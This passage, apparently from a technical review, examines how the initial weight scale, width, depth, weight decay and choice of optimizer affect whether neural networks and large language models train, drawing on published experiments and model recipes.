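Under μP, the middle weights start with variance 1/m, which preserves the signal as in He's rule. The output weights have size 1/m, so the backward signal reaching each neuron is also of order 1/m. A step with learning rate η then changes each middle weight by about 1/m. At width 10,000, this is only 1% of the weight's initial size, but the changes are correlated. Summed over a neuron's m incoming activations, they change its input by an amount of order one, so features can change substantially. Because the middle weights start large enough to preserve the signal, μP also avoids the plateau that lengthens with width under mean-field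 scaling.

After its large first step, Hajjar and colleagues' network trains, in the infinite-width limit, like a μP network that drops the random initial values of its middle weight matrices after the first update. Neither network clearly outperformed the other in their experiments.

Chen, Yang and colleagues proved a convergence result for μP at infinite width and any depth. It covers twice-differentiable activations such as tanh, sigmoid and SiLU, but not ReLU. The inner products between training inputs must be non-zero and differ in absolute value, which holds with probability one for inputs from a continuous distribution. This condition excludes some artificial datasets, such as XOR with inputs coded as −1 and 1, where some inputs are at right angles and so have an inner product of zero. Under these conditions, the activations of the training examples remain linearly independent in every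 layer at every step, even though they move far from where they started.

If the weights stop changing, the network must then have zero error. The proof is Wang's argument for finite networks, with the examples' activations in place of the output gradients. Like Wang's argument, the theorem doesn't prove that training ever stops. It also gives no rate of convergence.

Chen, Yang and colleagues trained SiLU networks with four weight layers and widths from 8 to 4,096 on ten images of aeroplanes and cars. They measured how far the activations moved and how close they came to linear dependence. In wide networks, the activations hardly moved under the standard and kernel scalings. Under mean-field scaling they moved but became nearly dependent as the width grew. Only under μP did they move and stay independent. The networks reached a training loss below 0.05 within 1,000 steps at every width.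 This is consistent with Hajjar and colleagues' theorem about four-layer mean-field networks, because the chain estimate puts their plateau at only a few units of time, and these runs lasted 100. ReLU networks under μP also learned features without losing independence, although the μP theorem does not cover them.

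## Controlled experiments that vary the initial scale

Most of the theorems above hold in a limit, such as infinite width, initial weights approaching zero or infinitely small steps. Experiments can use networks of ordinary size and change only the initial scale or the width. Each experiment also has a fixed number of training steps and random starts, which limits what can be concluded from a failed run.

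### Which deep ReLU networks start to train

Hanin and Rolnick tested their variance rule on fully connected ReLU networks up to 100 layers deep, with width equal to depth. They drew the weights from several common distributions and trained on MNIST with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 1,024 images. For each network they counted the epochs until test accuracy reached 20%, twice the accuracy of random guessing. They ran each setting from five random starts, for at most 100 epochs.

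Networks whose initial weights had variance 2/n_in started training quickly even when they were deep. The 100-layer network started sooner than the 10-layer one, although it was also ten times wider. With other variances, deeper networks had more trouble starting. Even a small error in the variance mattered. At the time, the versions of He's rule in the software libraries Keras and PyTorch cut off the normal distribution at two standard deviations. This lowers the variance by 23%, which shrinks the mean squared signal about 10¹¹-fold over 100 layers.

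To study width separately, Hanin and Rolnick kept He's variance and compared five arrangements of layers, with 100 random starts each. Three had equal numbers of layers of width 30 and width 10, in different orders. A fourth had constant width 15, which gives the same sum of 1/width over the layers, since 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15. These four needed about the same number of epochs to start training at any given depth. The fifth had constant width 20, which gives a smaller sum, and it started sooner at every depth. They conjecture that when signal sizes vary strongly between layers, some layers receive updates too small to change their random weights, while others receive updates so large that they make the weights random again.

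In residual networks, the scale of each block's output plays a similar role. Hanin and Rolnick used single-layer blocks of width 5 and multiplied each block's output by a factor before adding it to the signal. The signal grew exponentially with the number of blocks when every factor was 1, but levelled off when the factor shrank geometrically from block to block. Over 100 random starts per setting, the average signal size was a good predictor of how quickly training began.

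These runs cover only the start of training. A hundred epochs is about 5,900 steps, or 59 units of gradient-flow time. A four-layer chain with Γ = 1 moves away from zero in that time only if α is at least 0.09. A network that never reached 20% accuracy may therefore still have been on a plateau when the run ended.

### Deep, narrow networks that collapse to a constant

Some failures do not depend on the initial scale. Lu, Karniadakis and Su (2018), in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets*, trained a ReLU network with ten weight layers of width 2 to compute |x| for inputs between −√3 and √3. Two weight layers are enough to represent this function exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). But about 90% of the runs collapsed, usually to a constant equal to the average of |x|. The result was the same with three standard initialization rules and eight optimizers.

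The collapse usually exists before training starts. Biases start at zero, so each neuron's sum on a given input is positive or negative with equal probability. With probability 2^(−m), all m neurons in a layer are inactive, and the layer outputs only zeros. For a network with L weight layers, the chance that the signal from a given input dies on the way is

1 − (1 − 2^(−m))^(L−1)

For m = 2 and L = 10, the probability that the signal dies for a given input is 92%. This is an upper bound on the chance of collapse, because the network becomes constant only if the signal dies for every input.

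Once a layer outputs zero for every input, only the parameters above it can change, and the network can output only a constant. Lu and colleagues proved that this constant is the mean of the targets under squared loss and their median under absolute error. All other gradients are exactly zero, so neither longer training nor batch noise can help.

The chance of collapse depends on the signs of the weights but not on their size. Lu and colleagues showed that this chance is the same for every symmetric weight distribution, so a sweep over α would find the same collapse rate at every scale. He's rule still preserves the average squared signal across these networks, but if the signal is zero in 92% of them, the other 8% must have a mean squared signal about 13 times that of the input.

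Lu and colleagues estimated the probability of collapse from a million random draws per setting. With ten layers, it was more than 60% at width 3, more than 10% at width 5, and about 1% at width 10. Their upper bound implies that a network of width 10 can have about 10 layers while keeping the risk below 1%, and a network of width 20 can have more than 10,000.

They also tested several remedies. Orthogonal starting matrices, which preserve lengths exactly, lowered the probability of failure only slightly. Rescaling each layer's output cannot revive a dead layer, because its outputs are all zero and remain zero when rescaled. Neither weight normalisation, which splits each weight vector into a length and a direction, nor dropout helped. Batch normalisation worked, and so did replacing ReLU with SELU, an activation that does not turn negative inputs into zeros.

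### Success rates that rise with width

Width helps two-layer networks for a different reason. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, trained student networks with the mean-field scaling 1/m on targets from a teacher network. In a two-dimensional example with four teacher neurons, a student with 5 neurons could miss some of them, although it had enough for an exact fit. Students with 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons recovered all four, but Bach and Chizat leave open how to explain success at a width as moderate as 20.

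Bach and Chizat ran a larger experiment to measure how often this works, using 100-dimensional inputs and a teacher with ten neurons. They trained each student for 10,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with batches of 100 fresh examples and a learning rate of 0.005. They did 30 runs at each width, each with a new random teacher and new starting weights, and counted a run as a success if its final loss was below 10⁻³. Narrow students often failed, and the success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width grew beyond ten.

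Under mean-field scaling, the size of each neuron's weights does not depend on the width, so widening the student mainly adds starting directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.1, so these directions are not close to the teacher's, and the successful students must have turned their neurons a long way. Zhou and colleagues' method of drawing random neurons until some lie near each teacher neuron would need an enormous width in 100 dimensions, whereas gradient descent needed far fewer neurons in this setting.

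A run with a final loss above 10⁻³ may be converging slowly rather than trapped. Zhou and colleagues' theorem for a similar problem guarantees only that the loss falls like 1/t near a solution.

### Weights made of several small factors

The harm from small initial weights is clearest when each weight is a product of several factors. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) replaced every weight of a network with a product of D factors and applied weight decay to the factors. This is equivalent to a penalty that drives many of the original weights to exactly zero, so the trained network is sparse. For D = 2 the penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for larger D it favours zeros more strongly.

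Earlier work initialized the factors with the standard rules for ordinary weights. In Kolb and colleagues' experiments, this consistently failed for D > 2 and worked in only a few cases for D = 2, because multiplying the factors makes the weights too small. In a layer with 300 inputs, if each factor has variance 1/300, a product of four factors has a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.058 for an ordinary weight. The mean squared signal shrinks by a factor of 27 million in one layer, and ReLU then halves it.

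One correction is to give each factor the variance Var[w]^(1/D), so that the product has the right variance. In the example, each factor then has a standard deviation of 0.49. This was not enough for deep factorisations, because the product of several Gaussian numbers is usually tiny and occasionally very large, as in Shamir's chain. The geometric mean of the absolute value is about half the standard deviation for a single Gaussian weight, but only about 1/13 for a product of four and 1/570 for a product of ten.

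Kolb and colleagues saw the consequences in a ResNet-18 where each weight was a product of ten factors. Its accuracy fell, and many weights stayed close to zero throughout training, even without weight decay. Zero is a saddle point when there is no weight decay, so these weights were probably on a plateau rather than in a local minimum.

They also redraw any factor whose absolute value is below ε^(1/D), for a small ε > 0, or above (2σ)^(1/D), where σ is the standard deviation intended for the whole weight. Each weight therefore starts with an absolute value between ε and 2σ. Biases usually start at zero, but gradient descent can never change a bias whose factors are all zero.

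The learning rate also affected sparsity. With four factors per weight, a small fully connected network reached the same test accuracy at a low rate as at a high one, but only the high rate produced a sparse network, with 99.4% of its weights at zero.

### Starting weights that are too large

When the initial weights are large, the main problem is instability. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They used full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates and stopped each run when its loss reached 0.01. They then repeated the experiment with all initial weights multiplied by 5 and by 10.

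With initial weights at the usual scale, the largest curvature of the loss rises during training, and gradient descent becomes unstable if this curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With larger initial weights, the curvature was highest at the beginning. Training was highly unstable and diverged at many learning rates normally considered small. At 5 times the usual scale, the runs that converged still behaved roughly like those at the usual scale. At 10 times, training diverged even at learning rates low enough for the standard network to follow gradient flow closely, and the final weights were very large.

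The size of this effect is plausible. Near a good fit, most of the curvature comes from the squared gradients of the output, which grow like α^(2L−2) with the initial scale α in a ReLU network without biases. With three weight layers, a tenfold increase in α multiplies these squared gradients by 10,000, and the largest stable learning rate falls by the same factor.

The "usual scale" here was PyTorch's default, which has a variance of 1/(3n_in). Five times the default is therefore only about twice He's standard deviation, and 10 times the default is about four times He's. This makes experiments hard to compare without knowing the variance itself.

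Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, mapped the effect of the learning rate and the initial variance together. They started with a linear student that has a single weight matrix and learns a teacher matrix of rank one and norm one. Each step multiplies the student's random starting weights by 1 − η and adds η times the teacher's matrix. Learning becomes visible when the teacher's direction stands out from the random background as a separate, larger singular value. For a square matrix whose entries start with variance α² divided by the number of columns, their threshold gives the number of steps

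t = log(1 + α) / (−log(1 − η))

With η = 0.01, this takes 10 steps at α = 0.1, 69 steps at α = 1 and 239 steps at α = 10. A smaller initial scale is always better in this model because a single layer has no saddle at zero. Gradient descent overshoots but still converges when η is between 1 and 2, and diverges when η is larger. Park and colleagues found a map of the same general form in non-linear and multilayer networks, and in the final test loss of deep networks trained on real data.

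Horii and Has (2025) looked for a single best variance in *Optimal Initialization Scale for Neural Networks with Locally Quadratic Loss Landscapes*. They derived an upper bound on the final loss of stochastic gradient descent near a minimum, and this bound is smallest when the initial variance equals the mean square of the final weights. On MNIST, small fully connected networks that met this condition reached lower training loss and higher test accuracy than networks initialized with He's rule. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, He's rule was the best of the initializations they tested, and it came close to meeting the condition.

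The experiments are more convincing than the derivation. In the derivation, the final distribution of the weights does not depend on the initialisation, so the bound holds for every initial variance. Choosing the variance that minimises the bound tightens it but does not lower the loss. The condition also refers to the final weights, which are unknown before training. In the kernel regime the weights barely move, so almost any initial variance would meet the condition.

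### Transformers that memorise or combine rules

A network can also fit its training data perfectly and still fail at the intended task. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, studied this in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each input is one of 16 symbols followed by two of eight "anchors". Each anchor stands for a fixed random reshuffling of the symbols, and the network has to apply both reshufflings in turn. The networks were trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors and tested on the other 19. A network can handle the new pairs if it learns each reshuffling separately, but not if it memorises the training pairs.

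The transformers had two layers, and each weight matrix started with variance α²/n_in. Ali trained them for 15,000 steps with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay, at six values of α and six of the decay γ, with three random starts each. Without decay, test accuracy was between 13% and 17% at every α. With γ = 0.003 or more, it was about as low when α was at least 0.7. The good results came at γ = 0.0003 and 0.001, and were best for α between 0.8 and 1.1. Accuracy peaked at 90%, with α = 0.8 and γ = 0.001.

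Earlier work by Zhongwang Zhang and colleagues had recommended small initial weights for tasks of this kind. To test this advice, Ali ran 12 random starts at each of several scales, with weight decay switched on for only 5,000 steps in the middle of training:

| α | Runs above 50% test accuracy | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 of 12 | 64% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 12 of 12 | 85% | 91% |
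| 1.1 | 12 of 12 | 97% | 97% |

The four failures at α = 0.5 ended between 18% and 27%, while some other runs at this scale reached 99%. If the scale made no difference, the chance that all four failures among these 36 runs would occur at α = 0.5 would be below 1%. This is fairly good evidence that the scale matters, although it comes from a single task and Ali chose the decay timing to suit each scale.

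Ali's explanation uses a simplified linear model. In this model, memorising a pair needs only one weight matrix, and its speed does not depend on α. Combining rules needs a product of two matrices, and its initial speed is proportional to α². With a small α, memorisation therefore finishes first, and weight decay has to remove it before the rule-combining solution can take over. This does not fully explain the failures, because at α = 0.5 the model predicts that the slower process is half complete after about 640 steps, far fewer than the 20,000 in each run.

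The timing of the decay mattered as much as its strength. At α = 0.8, decay during the first 5,000 steps gave 15% accuracy, the same as no decay, while decay during the next 5,000 gave 93%. With four layers, the best schedules averaged only about 50%, with some runs staying below 20%, and constant decay gave 15%.

### Delayed success and the size of the weights

In some tasks, a network fits the training data early but generalises only much later, a phenomenon called grokking. *Omnigrok* (2023), by Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark, relates this delay to the norm of the weights. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data at a large norm, and weight decay then slowly reduces the norm to the range where the network generalises. A large initial scale can therefore delay success on new data even when the training loss falls quickly.

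Ali's grokking experiment varied the weight decay schedule but not the initial scale. The transformers learned addition modulo 67 from 40% of all possible sums. With constant decay, they reached 95% test accuracy after about 700 steps. When decay was active only between 10% and 60% of the way through training, they needed about 3,500 steps. Both schedules ended near 100%, but stopping at 3,000 steps would have made the delayed schedule look like a failure.

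### Why a sweep over scale alone is ambiguous

For a ReLU network without biases, changing α at a fixed learning rate changes two things at once. If θ = αu, each step of gradient descent on θ is equivalent to

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ − (η/α²) ∇ᵤR(αuₖ)

and the output is α^L f(x; u). Making α ten times smaller therefore makes the output 10^L times smaller and the effective learning rate for u 100 times larger. A sweep over α at one learning rate cannot separate these effects. Hanin and Rolnick note that a learning rate adjusted to the depth could compensate for a wrong variance, but they, like Chatterjee, used a single rate throughout.

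The effect of the initial scale also depends on the optimiser. Adam's steps are about the size of the learning rate η even when the gradient is tiny. In Ali's transformers, η was 0.003 and most weights started at about 0.06 when α = 0.5, so a weight could double in about 20 steps. A long plateau near zero is therefore unlikely to explain the four failures.

Fixing the length of training creates a second ambiguity, because when training is as short as Chatterjee's, a run on a long plateau looks the same as one that is permanently stuck. Matveev and colleagues avoided this problem for runs that eventually succeed by training until the loss reached a target, but the other runs still need a limit on training length.

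Small numbers of random starts can also hide failures. If no run fails in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% confidence level:

| Runs per setting | Example | Failure rate that zero failures leave possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ali's grid; Kolb and colleagues | up to 63% |
| 5 | Hanin and Rolnick's variance test; Boursier and colleagues' five-dimensional ReLU runs | up to 45% |
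| 12 | Ali's success counts | up to 22% |
| 30 | Bach and Chizat | up to 10% |
| 100 | Hanin and Rolnick's width test | up to 3% |

Averages over three runs are unreliable too. Ali trained the two-layer transformer with constant decay at α = 0.8 in two experiments with three random starts each. The mean test accuracy was 91% in one and 77% in the other.

### A sweep that would separate the causes

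A better experiment would vary the initial scale, the learning rate and the training time together, and report the share of failed runs at each combination. It should use the same random draws u at every scale α, so that changing α changes only the scale of the initial weights. Saving the loss and the weight norm at 10³, 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶ steps would show the effect of training time without extra runs. The experiment should also run each setting with and without weight decay, because Ziyin and colleagues' ResNet-18 test varied the decay but not the scale.

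The mechanisms described so far predict different patterns for small learning rates:

| Cause of failure | With longer training | With a larger α |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau near zero | fewer failures | fewer failures |
| Trap from weight decay | no change | no failures above a threshold set by γ and Γ |
| Early alignment in a two-layer ReLU network | no change | fewer failures, by an amount that depends on the data |
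| Dead layer in a narrow network | no change | no change |

At large α, a further cause appears. Runs diverge, and a lower learning rate prevents this.

The chain model turns the first two rows into numbers. Without decay, a chain with L ≥ 3 layers fails to leave zero within k steps if α is below about

((L−2)·Γ·η·k)^(−1/(L−2))

With four layers, training for 100 times as many steps lowers this boundary by a factor of 10. Weight decay adds another boundary near (γ/Γ)^(1/(L−2)), which doesn't depend on the learning rate η or the number of steps k. The failures are plateaus if the measured boundary keeps moving as training continues, and traps if it stops.

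Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Doing this for every combination of seven scales, five learning rates and two weight decay settings takes 21,000 runs. This is feasible for small networks. All of Ali's experiments together took about 20 hours of processor time without a graphics card, although runs of a million steps would take far longer. Only small scales and low learning rates need the longest runs, because the chain predicts the longest plateaus there.

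## What the training of large models shows

A sweep of that size is not feasible for large models. A single training run of Trinity Large, a language model from 2026, used 2,048 graphics processors. The evidence on large models therefore comes from developers' published recipes, ablations (comparisons that change one part of a recipe) and scattered reports of failed runs.

### The initial weights of recent models

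OLMo 2, a family of open language models with up to 32 billion weights, starts every weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights, uses a standard deviation of 0.5/√m for its initial weights, where m is the model's width (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). According to the report, the same formula matches the value in DeepSeek-V3, another large model.

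| Model | Width m | Standard deviation | He's rule at this width | Variance × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.022 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5,120 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| Trinity Nano | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.25 |
| Trinity Large | 3,072 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.25 |

The last column is the constant c from the recursion for signal sizes. In a plain ReLU network with c = 0.25, each layer would cut the mean squared signal to an eighth of its size, leaving about 10⁻⁵⁴ of it after 60 layers. Trinity Large has 60 layers, but its architecture keeps the signal from shrinking, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

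A transformer block has two branches, an attention layer that moves information between tokens and a small fully connected network. Each branch adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole model. Many recipes make these additions small at the start of training. The GPT-2 recipe of 2019 divides the standard deviation of each branch's last matrix by √(2N), where N is the number of blocks. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) explains that the branches start independent with mean zero, so their variances add, and 2N branches with variance 1/(2N) contribute a total variance of about one however many blocks the model has. The baseline models in *ArchSpace* (2026) combine a standard deviation of √(2/(5m)) with a division by √N. Trinity instead normalises each branch's output and multiplies it by a gain that starts at 1/√60 ≈ 0.13.

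Other recipes follow μP more closely. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) uses a variant called μP++, which puts a multiplier on every branch and initializes each matrix with a variance of one over its number of inputs. This worked better across model sizes than giving all matrices the same standard deviation and scaling it only with the model's width.

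### Layers that start at zero

Some models set the last matrix of each branch to zero at the start of training. The text and image model in *NeoMME* (2026) does this in both branches, so every block initially passes its input on unchanged. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) compared starting these matrices at zero with starting them at a standard deviation of 0.02 in all the models it tested, and the zero start gave a lower loss.

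The recipes set only the last matrix of each residual branch to zero, which is safe because that matrix can still learn. In the residual block from the section on weight decay, the output is u(1 + w₂w₁)v·x. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so it can be nonzero even when w₂ is zero. If w₂ starts at zero and w₁ does not, the first update moves w₂, and w₁ can start learning at the second. If both start at zero, neither ever moves and the branch never contributes to the output. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction for transformer branches.

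Setting the last matrix to zero can do harm in some branches. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) studies a model that predicts hidden parts of its input from the visible parts, and sets the last matrix to zero in the fully connected branches but not in attention, because only attention carries information from the visible parts to the hidden ones.

### Which weights decay

In OLMo 2, each step multiplies most weights by 1 − 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. At the 32B model's peak learning rate, a weight with no gradient would shrink by half in about 11,600 steps. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the peak shrinkage is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per step, which would halve such a weight in about 3,800 steps.

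Developers disagree about which parameters to exempt from weight decay. Beam exempts biases and the gains of its normalisation layers. OLMo 2 exempts the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. An official configuration described in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) also exempts embeddings but applies decay to gains and biases. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) recommends decay for gains on a branch's input but not on its output, where decay would shrink the branch's contribution.

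Weight decay of the usual strength does not seem to push these models towards zero. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained versions of a small OLMo 2 model with decay coefficients of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The standard 0.1 or a larger coefficient gave the lowest validation loss, depending on the training regime.

### Why shortcuts and normalisation help

If all the branches of a transformer output zero, the embeddings still reach the output matrix through the skip connections. The model can then learn which tokens tend to follow each token, so its loss starts to fall while the blocks are still inactive. A plain network has no skip connections, so a single zero layer makes it output zero for every input.

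Normalisation protects the size of this signal. RMSNorm, the usual version in language models, divides a vector h by

√(mean(h²) + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As long as the mean square of h is well above ε, multiplying h by a constant changes nothing. Trinity applies RMSNorm just before the output matrix, so that matrix receives inputs of normal size however small the embeddings are. On this direct path, training does not have to grow several small factors together.

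In a normalised network, weights that are too small can cause instability instead of a plateau. The derivative of a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the size of its input, so small embeddings produce large gradients in the early layers. The OLMo 2 team found that weight decay steadily shrank the embeddings while the gradient norm grew, and that the gradient norm jumped more often than in a run without this decay.

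### What Adam does to the chain

Adam changes a weight by

η · ĝ/(√v̂ + ε)

where ĝ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is again a small constant. Take the three-layer chain with Γ = 1 at w = 0.01. Its raw gradient is w²(1 − w³), or about 10⁻⁴. With η = 0.001, plain gradient descent moves the weight by 10⁻⁷, while Adam's first step is 0.001, a tenth of the weight's size. Adam reaches w = 0.5 in fewer than 500 steps. Gradient descent at the same learning rate needs about 98,000.

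This comparison overstates Adam's advantage, because gradient descent can use a larger η. For three layers, gradient descent is stable at the minimum up to η ≈ 0.67, and at that rate it would escape in about 150 steps. Adam is much faster from four layers on, where gradient descent needs about 10,000 steps even at its stability limit and Adam still needs about 500.

Adam's help ends when the gradient falls far below ε. The table gives the first step at w = 0.01.

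| Depth L | Gradient | Adam step, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Adam step, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.00η | 0.91η |
| 4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99η | 0.09η |
| 6 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01η | 0.00001η |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰η | 10⁻¹³η |

With Adam's ε at 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate η of 0.001, the six-layer chain still escapes within about 1,000 steps, because its steps grow quickly with the weights. The ten-layer chain would need about 12 billion steps. The OLMo 2 team lowered Adam's ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ and saw the loss fall faster early in training, which is consistent with this.

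AdamW also weakens the trap from weight decay because it subtracts the decay, ηγw, separately from the gradient step. With γ = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the decay is 0.001η and the gradient step is about η, so the weights of the three-layer chain grow. Under plain gradient descent with the same decay, every initial weight below 0.100 collapses to zero. With AdamW, the trap returns only where ε makes the gradient step smaller than the decay. For ten layers and ε = 10⁻⁸, this happens at weights below about 0.075.

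These calculations assume an exact gradient. With random batches, Adam divides the average gradient by the typical size of a single batch's gradient. If the average is 1% of that size, the weight drifts in the useful direction by about 1% of η per step.

### The vanishing-curvature study

Experiments support the claim that adaptive methods such as Adam leave flat regions faster. In *Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods*, Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues (2021) first examined the chain with weights drawn uniformly between −√3 and √3. As in Shamir's chain, the product of the weights is usually tiny, with a typical size that shrinks like (√3/e)^L, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³ for 64 layers. The gradient and the largest second derivatives shrink at the same rate. Training therefore begins near a saddle whose downhill directions are almost flat, although no single weight is especially small.

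A width that grows in proportion to the depth prevents this, as Du and Hu had found for linear networks. Their tests used networks far outside that range, all initialized with He's rule and each trained from ten random starts:

- A ReLU network with 128 layers of 32 neurons learned to classify Fashion-MNIST with RMSprop, a predecessor of Adam that also divides by the recent size of the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent struggled to leave the initial plateau.
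- An image network with 500 layers, a ResNet without its normalisation and shortcuts, learned CIFAR-10 with RMSprop and no learning rate schedule. Stochastic gradient descent could not train it.

On the chain, the number of steps RMSprop needed did not depend on depth. Adding random noise to gradient descent sped up its escape, but the escape was still orders of magnitude slower than with RMSprop at every noise level and stable learning rate tested.

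The study ran ten starts per setting and found a large difference, so it is good evidence about the optimisers, but it did not vary α. The flatness came from multiplying many narrow layers. The result is weaker evidence about transformers, because their shortcuts and normalisation already remove most of that flatness.

### Changing the scale in language models

In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights on 36 billion tokens with AdamW. They gave each matrix's initial weights a standard deviation of n_in^(−q), where n_in is the matrix's number of inputs, and varied q. The usual scale is q = ½. At q = 1 and a width of 2,048, the standard deviation is about 0.0005, which is 45 times smaller than usual.

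Training did not stall in any of these cases. Smaller initial weights lowered the validation loss at every model size, by about 0.05 for the smallest model but only 0.003 for the largest. The gain shrank partly because of RMSNorm's ε. At q = 1 and width 2,048, the mean square of the signal is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the common ε of 10⁻⁵, so normalisation no longer restores the signal's size. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² cut the largest model's loss by 0.038 at q = 1 but by only 0.001 at q = ½. Changing the attention layers to stop them from concentrating on the first token cut the loss by about another 0.047 at q = 1.

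The loss got worse again when q exceeded 1. Hang and colleagues calculated that, at width m, the branches' total output relative to the embeddings scales as m^(1−q). At q = 1.25 and width 2,048, this output is about 15% of the embeddings' size, so the blocks barely change their input early in training. It is unclear from the final loss whether these models spent time on a plateau or learned more slowly throughout.

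At q = 1, the rows of the weight matrices first lined up along a few directions and later spread out. This resembles early alignment in two-layer ReLU networks, but the models reached a lower loss than those initialized at the usual scale. In Ali's small transformers, by contrast, only the smallest scale sometimes led to failed training.

An image network was less sensitive to the initial scale. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that a nine-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a standard recipe for stochastic gradient descent reached 94.2% accuracy from both an initial scale of 0.1 and one of 2.5. With Adam, the difference was 0.6 percentage points. The paper used a minimal recipe, with a low learning rate and no weight decay, to isolate the effect of the initial scale, so the standard recipe may erase that effect.

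### Published failures

The failures that developers describe are mostly instabilities. OLMo 2's predecessor drew the initial weights of the last matrix in each branch with a standard deviation of 1/√(2·m·l), where m is the width and l the layer. At width 4,096, this falls from 0.011 in the first layer to 0.002 in the 32nd. The model's training suffered from sudden jumps in the loss and the gradient. OLMo 2 uses 0.02 everywhere instead. To compare the two schemes, the team shortened the initial phase in which the learning rate rises, so that instabilities appeared quickly. With the old scheme, 0.40% of gradient norms were at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000, compared with 0.03% with the new one. The new scheme converged slightly more slowly. Early runs of Trinity Large were also unstable, in the part that decides which weights process each token.

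In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight training runs of a small language model did not converge. The runs differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. The three failed runs had perplexities (the exponential of the cross-entropy) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, against 19.0 to 19.7 for the others. A model that outputs zero for every token has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands, so all three had moved far from that state. With eight runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 76%. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), which uses the same data and number of steps, also reports that a substantial fraction of runs fail. It cites a study of random seeds that used a more carefully tuned recipe. In that study, about one run in 25 finished training but was an outlier, on average over model sizes. At 410 million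 weights, the rate was one in five.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) traces two transformer-specific failures to the wrong initial scale. Either all tokens end up with similar representations, or attention becomes so concentrated that training is unstable. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studied small transformers whose loss stays high before a sudden drop. Their representations also became similar, but only after a few training steps, so these plateaus do not come from a signal that was already lost at the start. In one task, about 80% of the outputs were repetitions after some 50 steps. In 1,000-layer transformers that generate images, *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) found a collapse under both zero and standard initialization of the branches' last matrices, so changing their scale did not prevent it.

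None of these reports measures how often large models get stuck near zero weights. The rate also can't be calculated from successful runs alone, because developers seldom publish the runs they abandon. Models trained successfully at both ends of the table's eightfold range of c, but this does not show that a scale ten times smaller would have failed.

Developers also choose training recipes by testing them on small models. *Apertus* (2025) tested each major design choice by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Short tests can mislead, as the OLMo 2 team found when it compared learning rates. A rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ gave a lower training loss than 3 × 10⁻⁴ at first, and the order reversed only well after 200 billion tokens. A short test of initial scales could favour the wrong one in the same way, since a smaller scale may slow training early on but give better results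 later.
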